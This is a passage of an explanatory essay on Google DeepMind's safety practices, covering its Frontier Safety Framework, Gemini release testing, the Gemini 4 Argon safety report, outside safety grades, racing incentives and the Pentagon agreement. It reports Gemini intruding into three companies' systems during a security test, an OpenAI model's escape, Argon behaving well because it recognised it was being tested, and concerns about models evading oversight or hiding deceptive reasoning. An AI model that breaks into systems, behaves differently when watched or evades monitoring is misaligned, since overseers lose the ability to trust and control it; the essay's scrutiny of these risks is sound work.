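Meta and OpenAI were also using their discretion to publish less that spring. Fortune noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

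### What the Frontier Safety Framework requires

Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Version 3.1 (2026) sets critical capability levels. A model reaches one when it has the minimum abilities needed to contribute to severe harm if nobody adds safeguards.

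| Danger | Critical capability level, in brief | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result | 2+ |
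| Faster AI research | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | 3 |
| Automated AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security numbers refer to a scale for protecting model weights from the research organisation RAND, and a higher number means protection against more capable thieves. Google DeepMind added Level 2+, which is meant to stop dishonest insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state.

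Version 3.1 also introduced two tracked capability levels, which mark a lower degree of danger. A model reaches the one for weapons when it could contribute to significant but not severe harm. It reaches the one for stealth and situational awareness when it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without added safeguards, Google can't rule out it "significantly undermining human control".

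Google tests a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, so that a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response. When a model reaches a critical level, Google must write a safety case, and an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before anyone outside the company gets the model.

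Google keeps a lot of discretion at each step. It involves outsiders only "where required or appropriate". It can skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers if the internal body agrees. After a warning, it may move the alert threshold if it decides the model is still far from the critical level.

Google may also consider its competitors' safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. Suppose it has a model that would help hackers, and another company already sells one that is just as helpful and easier to misuse. Google can conclude that its own release would add little risk, and it may be right, because the hackers could use the other model anyway. But once one company has released something dangerous, every other company can reason the same way, and the total risk can become high even though each later release adds little. DeepMind made a similar argument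 for publishing Chinchilla in 2022.

The framework is weakest on stopping development. At Seoul, Google promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. The framework requires safeguards against misuse only before external release, so Google can keep training a model that has reached a critical level for weapons or hacking. Google must protect the model's weights, but it can use less than the recommended security if its protection matches what other companies give similar models. For models that speed up AI research, the rules also cover high-risk use by Google's own staff, but not further development.

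Google DeepMind admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is young. It also argues that some of the framework's protections would do society much less good if only one company adopted them. That is a fair point about model theft, since a thief who can't steal Gemini might steal a similar model from a less careful company. But it means the framework requires less of Google when other companies take fewer precautions.

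### Three Flash models in six weeks

Google DeepMind does not test every model in full. For Gemini 3 Flash, the company relied on the results for Gemini 3 Pro because 3 Flash was less capable, according to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. This makes sense, since a weaker model from the same family is unlikely to be more dangerous.

The company stretched this reasoning in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) rely on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the company called its most generally capable model. Because earlier models had reached the alert threshold for hacking, the company tested both Flash models again in that area and found them below the critical level. It judged that they had no material new abilities in the other areas.

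Yet Google's card for 3.6 Flash compares it with 3.1 Pro on ten benchmark results, and 3.6 Flash did better on all ten. It scored 49% on a test of long software engineering tasks, against 12% for 3.1 Pro, and 63.9% against 42.6% on MLE-Bench, which measures machine learning engineering. AI research is one of the framework's danger areas, so this looks like a material increase. Google could fairly reply that the critical level is much higher than anything MLE-Bench measures, because a model reaches it only by speeding up AI progress as a whole. A company would also naturally pick benchmarks on which its new product does well. But a full test of 3.6 Flash would have been much more reassuring than an argument based on the older model.

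Google DeepMind did run a full assessment of the next model, three weeks later. In the tests reported in *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), experts sought the model's help with weapons. On average they did only modestly better than with the web, but some of them got accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios tested. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for weapons but not the critical level, because average scores were modest and experts had to steer the model explicitly to get some details.

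That conclusion is defensible, because the critical level concerns people with limited resources, who would not have such experts. Google's decision to rule out the lower, tracked level too is harder to follow. It said the model lacked the practical depth to complete the most important routes to harm. The two tests may have used different scenarios, but Google doesn't explain in the card why a model close enough to severe harm to trigger an alert was safely below the threshold for lesser harm.

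Another 20 days later, Google released 3.8 Flash and went back to relying on a comparison with an older model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reported no material increase over 3.7 Flash in the framework's danger areas. Those areas include hacking, where 3.7 Flash had already triggered an alert. But Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* attributed part of the improvement in the two new models' shared core to "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity". Google limited the Cyber version to vetted defenders because it had weaker safeguards. It released the ordinary version to the public with safeguards against misuse, which probably mattered more for safety than the exact test results.

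### Did Google ever hold a model back?

Google eventually shelved the delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro. The most likely reason seems to be its quality. The model was months behind schedule, and the Flash models were improving so quickly that Google would have struggled to justify charging more for a late Pro model. Google does not appear to have cited safety, though it would have had good reason to take credit for such a decision, and there is no sign that officials blocked the model. The decision is therefore poor evidence that Google was showing restraint.

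Gemini 4 Argon is much better evidence. On 30 September Google gave it only to cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme, which gives trusted organisations early access. "Safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach," Kavukcuoglu wrote, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Google wanted to use the first users' feedback to strengthen the safeguards. In early testing, the model had found a critical flaw in hospital software that earlier frontier models had missed, and a criminal could use the same ability.

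The test results support Google's explanation. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company wrote that it could not rule out that Argon without safeguards was "approaching" three thresholds: the critical levels for hacking and for biological information, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Google had ruled out all three for 3.7 Flash less than two months before.

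Officials may also have influenced the decision. Google took part in the voluntary US process for early government access, and it had seen in June what happened to Anthropic's models when the administration was unhappy. But Google cited misuse, and safety seems to have been the main reason.

The restriction lasted 13 days. Google widened access on 13 October, including to developers through its API, according to Playtech's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*. The first users got a more permissive product than the public did later. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, described the early access as free of guardrails, so Google was relying on its choice of users for safety. The early access gave defenders a head start, much as Hassabis would recommend in Dublin the day after it ended.

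Google announced Carbon on 28 October with the same kind of restriction and no date for wider access, according to Mediasat's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful AI model* (2026). It skipped the restricted first stage for Neon, the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* said that developers and paying subscribers would start getting the model that day and that only a cybersecurity version would be limited to vetted users. Yet The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had found Neon to be a small improvement over Carbon.

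Google's explanation was that Neon had safeguards comparable to Carbon's. If those safeguards work as well as Google claims, the phased release had served its purpose and was no longer necessary. But Kavukcuoglu had tied the phased approach to a level of capability, and by November Google was selling access to roughly that level of capability to anyone with a subscription.

### The Argon safety report

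Google's documentation for Argon was far more thorough than the six pages it published for 2.5 Pro. On 13 October, Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217 pages, with separate chapters on independent external testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. It also covers loss of control and the model's honesty.

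thezvi welcomed the length but found the report frustrating. He couldn't tell what some of the scores meant, and thought Google had switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always won. He also reported that Argon was much better than its predecessors at noticing when it was being tested. In one case it reasoned that it must not hijack a compiler, a program that turns code into software, because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. It behaved well, but for a reason that might not apply when it thought nobody was writing a paper.

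Google DeepMind had previously argued that a model was unable to scheme, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reviewed that argument. A developer can argue this for a model that is not capable enough to deceive its overseers, without having to show that the model has good intentions, which is much harder. The argument is weaker for Argon because Google could no longer rule out that the model was approaching the threshold for stealth. The company therefore had to depend more on monitoring the model and on evidence about how it tends to behave.

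The report also found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. Seven weeks later Kavukcuoglu credited recursive self-improvement with the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities. Both statements could be true if AI had sped up work on particular models without changing the overall rate of progress. But if progress had become substantially faster, Google would have reached one of its own critical levels and would need a safety case and stronger security. Google itself measures the acceleration, and the framework gives no figure for "substantially".

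### The Gemini intrusions

In May 2026, Gemini intruded into three companies' systems during a test by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models. Google confirmed this only in September, after a press report, whereas OpenAI had disclosed its own models' escape in July.

None of Google's voluntary commitments clearly required it to tell the public. The White House commitments ask companies to share information about risks with governments and one another, but don't ask them to publish every incident. In the framework, Google DeepMind says it "aims" to inform the authorities when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The company had found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it considered its most capable model that May, had reached no critical level, so an AI system can evidently break into real companies without triggering this clause.

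The model cards Google published in July and August do not mention the intrusions. Each card covers one model, which may not have been the one Irregular was testing. But Google wrote in the August card that 3.7 Flash could tell when it was in a test but could not get around the restrictions. Readers deciding how much to trust that result would have wanted to know that another test of Gemini had recently led to intrusions at three companies.

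The delay is especially hard to reconcile with Hassabis's requests for cooperation on safety. He published his proposal for a standards body in July, between the test and Google's confirmation. Other developers could have checked their own tests for the same weakness over the summer if Google had publicly disclosed what had happened.

### What outside graders found

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, publishes the AI Safety Index. Its staff gather evidence from public documents and a questionnaire, and independent experts use it to grade AI companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, gives each company a percentage score for how well it identifies, measures and reduces risks.

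| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | D | 18% |
| Zhipu | F | D | – |
| DeepSeek | F | D | – |

Google DeepMind came third in both editions of the index, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and fourth in SaferAI's ratings, just below Meta. No company scored above a D in the July index for existential safety, the category closest to the risks Hassabis and Legg have warned about.

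These grades depend heavily on what a company publishes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the biological and chemical tests that companies reported for their leading models. It rated the level of detail as high for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, with more than ten evaluations, and moderate for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek had reported no such tests. A company that tested carefully in private would get little credit, which is reasonable because outsiders could not check its work. The AI Agent Index survey also found that Google mentioned outside testers of the Gemini app without naming them.

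The grades in the table also predate the Argon report. Google would probably score better now on how much it publishes, though the intrusions would count against it in any grading that considered how companies handle incidents. thezvi thought the practical decisions of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had so far seemed reasonable, but that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

### Hassabis's 30 days, applied to Google

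The body Hassabis proposed in July did not exist during these months, so Google could not have broken the body's 30-day rule. The rule also sets only a maximum, but applying the full 30 days shows how a thorough version would have fitted Google's schedule.

| Release since July 2026 | Date | Testers would have needed it by | Known outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | 21 June | None named in the card |
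| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 14 July | None named in the card |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 3 August | None named in the card |
| Gemini 4 Argon, first users | 30 September | 31 August | US government process, independent testers |
| Gemini 4 Argon, wider access | 13 October | 13 September | As above |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, first users | 28 October | 28 September | US government process |
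| Gemini 4 Neon | About 18 November | About 19 October | None mentioned in the launch post |

Google released the three Flash models 23 and 20 days apart. To allow a full review, it would have needed to give testers 3.8 Flash ten days before releasing 3.7 Flash, and Carbon two days before announcing Argon. The testers would often have been examining two generations at once. Google would also have needed to finish each model a month before selling it, and at this pace the next model would be nearly ready by the time the first went on sale.

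Hassabis never gave a figure for his frontier-model threshold, so nobody can check whether the Flash models would fall below it, as he might argue. In Google's August comparison, 3.7 Flash scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 55 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 57 for GPT-5.6 Terra. A threshold high enough to exempt 3.7 Flash would probably exempt those rivals too. He was in charge of Gemini only for the release of 3.6 Flash, a week after his essay.

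Argon and Carbon came closest to what he proposed, because Google took part in the government's voluntary process for both and limited the first release. Google has not said how many days officials had with either model, or whether it would have delayed release if they had found a problem.

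## Why do they keep building what they call dangerous?

In July 2026 Hassabis wrote that people could handle AI's technical risks only if they gave themselves enough time. He added, in a sentence thezvi quotes, that "as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that". His company released another Gemini model a week later.

The charge of hypocrisy is that someone who really believed their work might kill everyone would stop doing it. A chemist who thought her factory might poison the whole city would shut it down first and ask for better regulation afterwards. Hassabis and Legg signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI and went on building AGI. On this view, either they don't believe their own warnings or they care less about humanity than they claim.

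Some of their colleagues have stopped building it. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids, resigned in October 2026. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she left over Google's military contracts rather than fear of an AI apocalypse. But she also called racing to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea" in her resignation letter.

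But someone can believe that a catastrophe is possible and still think it unlikely. In April 2025 Hassabis told Perrigo that the risk of AI systems escaping human control was unknown, and that controlling them might turn out to be much easier than people expected. A person who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and thought others would build AGI anyway could keep building it without contradicting himself. Hassabis won't give a number, so it is hard to tell whether he reasons this way. He and his defenders have, however, given several reasons for continuing, and those can be tested.

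### Would it help if Google stopped alone?

At Davos, Hassabis said a pause was no use unless the whole world agreed to it. An example from game theory shows why someone might sincerely think so. Two labs, A and B, each choose to pause or race, and a higher number means a better result for that lab.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
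| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both labs race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

The result changes if the labs can watch each other. If B notices at once when A starts racing, and starts racing too, A gets 2 instead of 4. That is less than the 3 A gets while both pause, so A has no reason to break the pause. If B catches A only with probability *p*, A gets an average of 4 − 2*p* from racing, which is still below 3 whenever *p* is more than one half.

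Unfortunately, a race between the two labs is also stable. A lab that stops while the other keeps going drops from 2 to 1, so detection can sustain a pause but doesn't start one. The labs have to stop together, which is more or less what Hassabis accepted at Davos. His position is coherent, but it makes it more important that Google has not publicly agreed to embedded evaluators, who could provide this kind of detection.

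The example leaves out a great deal. The real race has more than two labs. If Google were 90% sure that each of six rivals would pause, and they decided independently, it would be only 53% sure that all six would. The labs could also do something between pausing and racing, such as delaying a training run by six weeks, as Anthropic said it would. The table also has no numbers for the public, who would suffer most of the harm in a catastrophe.

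It also leaves out the catastrophe. Suppose that if one or both labs race, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would take 20 points from each. That subtracts an average of 2 points from each lab's payoff in every box except the one where both pause.

| With the risk of disaster | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

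Now A would rather pause than race if B is pausing, even if B would never catch up. But if B is already racing, A still does better to join in, because in this version the danger exists whether or not A races. (If a second racer made a disaster much more likely, A might do better to stay out.) So a lab that believed the warnings might well join a race it wouldn't have started.

This is awkward for DeepMind because it started before its founders could say that half a dozen rivals were about to build the same thing and that stopping would change nothing. According to Ahmed, Hassabis told his London audience in April 2026 that he had known DeepMind would have "the field to ourselves for about four or five years" after its founding in 2010. In 2011, Legg was already calling AI his number one risk for the century. In those years, the founders could only have argued that somebody would get there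 eventually and that it had better be them.

### Is it safer to have careful developers in front?

If AGI is coming anyway, it might be best for the most careful people to build it first. They would study the most capable systems, set an example and have governments listen to them. The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man*, a review of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, described the book as an attempt to reassure readers that they would prefer him to reach AGI before Musk or Altman. The review also found Hassabis trustworthy, but pointed out that his trustworthiness doesn't settle whether anyone should be building AGI, given the risks.

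One difficulty with this argument is that nearly every AI developer can make it. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI because they didn't want Google to control AGI, and Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they wanted to be more careful. Each new careful developer added another competitor. They can't all be the safest, and a laboratory's founders are badly placed to judge whether theirs is.

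Good evidence that Google's presence had made its rivals safer could include a rival copying a safeguard that Google adopted first, or holding back a model because Google had held back a similar one. It could also include Google helping to pass a law that its rivals opposed. The timing would matter, since companies often improve their safeguards after a scandal or under pressure from officials, and Google should not get credit for those improvements.

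Some of the record does support Google. Legg co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) with DeepMind colleagues and researchers at OpenAI, including Amodei. The paper showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of which of two attempts was better, so nobody had to write down exactly what they wanted. The whole industry later used versions of the method to make chatbots more helpful and less likely to produce harmful answers. But the method also made chatbots far more pleasant to use, and it was an important step towards ChatGPT and the commercial race that followed.

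Hassabis's proposal for a standards body is probably a better example, because OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing such a body with Google within two months, though they had their own reasons to after the government's interventions in June. On other safeguards, Google followed its rivals. Anthropic published a policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic was also the first to promise embedded evaluators. Google may have done more in private.

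The evidence that Google sped up its rivals is more direct. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's biography, quotes his account of how OpenAI began after Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of the board it had set up to help keep AI safe. A decade later, Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* credited Hassabis in its headline with making OpenAI declare a "code red", an emergency effort to improve ChatGPT.

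OpenAI did the same to Google, which merged its two AI labs within months of ChatGPT's release. Nobody can know whether AI would have advanced more slowly without DeepMind. But each company has responded to the other's successes mainly by trying to catch up, and it is hard to find a case where one slowed down because the other had been careful.

### Do the benefits justify the risk?

Hassabis is most enthusiastic when he talks about the benefits. He told Perrigo that within ten years or a little more, AI might cure all diseases and help develop fusion power, better batteries and new superconductors. He said he would be very worried about society if he didn't know that something as transformative as AI was on its way.

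He can also point to a real achievement in AlphaFold. Datta, in *The deep mind of Demis Hassabis*, called it unequivocally beneficial, because anyone can use its database of 260 million protein structures, and it has helped speed up drug development. Finding one structure by experiment could take years. Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, and a researcher who knows a protein's shape can look for a molecule that fits it and changes what it does. Knowing the shape is only an early step towards a medicine, since the molecule still has to be safe and effective in people.

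Hassabis thinks AI will do the same for many other fields. In a conversation with Manyika published as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), he argued that most things in nature, from the behaviour of a cell to the shape of a mountain, have a structure that has stayed stable over time. That suggests a pattern that a neural network could learn. If he's right, AlphaFold is an early example of a very large class of discoveries.

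AlphaFold is a much weaker argument for building AGI, however. It predicts the shapes of molecules. It can't write malware, deceive its testers or decide to switch off a monitoring program. A company that built a hundred tools like it could do enormous good while taking little of the risk that Hassabis warns about, though somebody could still misuse a tool that designs molecules. Hassabis could reply that a specialised tool needs a scientist to decide what to ask it, whereas an AGI could think of the question itself, as in his test about Einstein and relativity. That is a fair reply, but an AI that chooses its own questions is also harder to control.

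The benefits could still justify building AGI, while leaving open how fast to do it. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose, very optimistically, that AGI would prevent a third of those deaths. A year's delay would then cost 20 million lives, which is a terrible price. But about 8 billion people are alive, so reducing the chance of extinction by a quarter of one percentage point would save 20 million lives on average:

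8 billion × 0.25% = 20 million

On these made-up figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if people can use it to cut the risk by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, and Legg's old range for the chance of extinction started at 5%. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would be born later, and counting them would favor delay even more. But it assumes that the whole field waits. If only Google waited, the year might achieve very little, which is the problem of the two labs again.

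Building AGI also raises the question of consent, which a surgeon must get from a patient even when the alternative to a dangerous operation is worse. Hassabis has called for governments and the public to be involved in decisions about AGI, but has continued building it in the meantime.

### How much could Hassabis decide?

Hassabis may be the wrong person to accuse. Google owns the models, and he has spent much of his career trying, and mostly failing, to limit what the company could do with them. He has less power than his title suggests, though he gave up some of it in return for things he wanted.

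In 2013, DeepMind had no product and no revenue. According to Mint's *Why Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014*, Hassabis said he sold the company because he needed about $7 billion to keep up with the technology giants and could barely raise $10 million at a time. Other companies were offering up to $10 million to researchers he paid $100,000. In the biography, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sir Demis Hassabis*, he recalled being fed up with justifying himself to investors and deciding to go to Google, get a huge number of computers, "and then I'll solve intelligence". Google paid $650 million and accepted his condition that it would never use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes.

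The condition was hard to enforce because, once Google owned DeepMind, the people who had asked for the promise worked for the company that had made it. If Google broke it, they could complain or resign, but they no longer had an independent organisation through which to hold Google to it.

Hassabis and Suleyman spent three years negotiating for a semi-independent DeepMind with a nine-member oversight board, an effort codenamed Project Mario. Hoffman offered $1 billion to back a walkout if the talks failed. But Pichai refused to let AI leave the core of Google, and according to Mint, Hassabis eventually stopped pushing for independence.

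He had an obvious reason to stay. Even in 2014, a billion dollars was only a seventh of what he thought he needed. Mint reported that Alphabet planned to spend $175–185 billion on AI infrastructure, far more than he could have raised by leaving. But he still had the option to leave, and he decided that reaching AGI mattered more than independence.

Hassabis later explained why he had changed his mind about formal safeguards, in a passage of Mallaby's book that Alexander Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) reproduces. He said that safety wasn't about governance structures, and that even a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He also thought people who wrote down firm principles years in advance would probably draw the lines in the wrong places. So he put his energy into building trust with Google's leaders. "You are now at the table,"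 he said, "so when a safety issue comes up, you can help to decide it."

This argument has some merit. The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know* described the book as a record of failed governance experiments, from the review panel for DeepMind's health work to OpenAI's non-profit board. But Turner pointed out that a person at the table faces the same pressure as a board, and has friends there, shares in the company and no duty to report to anyone outside. The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 is also a governance structure. Perhaps he trusts an outside body more than an internal one, and the intervening years may also have changed his view.

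In 2018, after employees protested, Google published AI principles that ruled out designing or deploying AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The principles contributed to Google's decision that year to give up its bid for a $10 billion defence contract. Hassabis, Legg and DeepMind also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

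Google removed the prohibitions from its principles on 4 February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, so Google did not act without consulting him.

He defended it to Perrigo that April. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said, because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. He also argued that anyone could already use open-source models for anything, and that these models were nearly as good as the best private ones. He wanted the company to focus its specially commissioned work on areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty to help.

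The 2018 text contained a test of benefits against risks, so Hassabis was right that this part was old. But it also had a separate list of forbidden applications, which Google had deleted. Turner objects that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. If the company weighs each case as it arises, it has made no promise that outsiders could catch it breaking.

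**The Pentagon agreement.** In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Google signed a classified agreement on 27 April, hours after more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google was one of eight companies the Pentagon named on 1 May, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported.

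The reported text allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It says the system "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This wording expresses a wish that Google cannot enforce, because the text gives it no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

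Turner had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, according to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company*, and he resigned in June. He published his account on 15 July, the day after Hassabis's essay. He says senior managers assured him throughout March that Google wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" deal. He used his holidays to write a 25-page alternative, with limits on automated targeting and a seven-person review body that would report to the chief scientist. He sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They never did, as far as Turner knows, and Google signed the deal a few weeks later.

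This is Turner's side of the story, and he tells readers that they can't check his descriptions of private conversations. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* reports that a Google spokesperson said the company had been receptive to his ideas. In May, the spokesperson had also said that Google still agreed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but he thinks Google should then have turned down the deal.

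Google's internal review can still stop some projects. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Turner quotes a Bloomberg report that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. To carry out such a review, Google needs to know what the customer will do, but under the April agreement it often won't know.

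This history matters for catastrophic risk because Google can rewrite its Frontier Safety Framework whenever it chooses, just as it could rewrite its old weapons policy. Google kept its promise to employees and the public while that was easy. When the pressure came from the American government instead, Google changed its principles, signed the contract and accepted some resignations.

Turner also sees a direct connection with loss of control. He guesses that the military will run Gemini on its own closed network, where Google's specialists can't check the model's written reasoning for signs of deception and nobody else has the training to do it. He hopes the military will learn how. If it doesn't, a deceptive model would be least likely to get caught in a place where it could do a lot of damage.

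Since he handed Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu in August 2026, Hassabis has been able to argue much more credibly that his control is limited. He can't use that to excuse earlier decisions, such as releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card or dropping the ban on weapons work. He also remains chair, and could say publicly if he thought Google was going too fast.

### What do the people in charge want?

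Kavukcuoglu, Pichai and Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who has returned to work on Gemini, now have more say than Hassabis over how fast it is developed. They have talked less than he has about catastrophe and more about winning.

Kavukcuoglu has promised human oversight of self-improving AI, but his "priority zero" is being at the frontier. Pichai, who has called the underlying risk of catastrophe "pretty high", told investors on an earnings call in July 2024 that the risk of spending too little on AI was dramatically greater than the risk of spending too much. He was talking about the risk to Google's business, which could find other uses for surplus data centres but might lose its place in the industry if it spent too little.

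Brin was the most open about the race. In a February 2025 memo to Gemini staff, reported by *The New York Times*, he wrote that the final race to AGI was under way and that Google could win it if people worked harder, suggesting about 60 hours a week. He may have been more cautious about military work in private. Turner quotes an April 2025 interview in which Hinton said he was very disappointed by Google's policy change, "particularly since I knew Sergey Brin didn't like military use of AI". Hinton speculated that Google feared bad treatment by the Trump administration, but said he had no inside information.

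All this fits a commercial explanation of Google's conduct. Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it next to search results, and people who ask a chatbot may not need to search. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, another review of the biography, described Pichai as more commercially minded than his predecessor, and Google as furious when OpenAI surprised everyone with ChatGPT. Nolan reported that Alphabet's shares fell by around 5% on the news of the August reshuffle, so investors evidently cared who ran Gemini. Jeff Dean, who left the same day after 27 years at Google, said that working outside a public company would let his team make decisions that weren't purely in a company's financial interest.

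A company that cared only about money would still do some safety work, because a Gemini model that helped somebody attack a hospital would be very bad for business. It would test its models, restrict the most dangerous ones for a while and support rules that also applied to its competitors, but it would not promise to slow down alone. Google has behaved in all these ways. A sincerely worried company in a race might behave in much the same way, so the record can't prove that money is Google's only motive. The clearest evidence of sincere worry would be Google giving up something valuable for safety when no law, customer or rival required it. The nearest example is its 13-day restriction of Gemini 4 Argon, though Google gave up little by doing that.

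The commercial explanation fits Google better than it fits Legg or Hassabis. Legg's warnings predate Google's chatbots, and Hassabis is now rich, has a Nobel Prize and could leave the race whenever he liked. Hassabis seems to stay because he badly wants to know how intelligence works. He calls understanding the universe "my religion, kind of" in the biography, and he asked Perrigo, "What more exciting adventure and pursuit could you have?"

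Mallaby opens his book with a similar confession from Hinton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once asked Hinton why he continued his research if he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. His pessimism was sincere, and he kept working at Google until 2023.
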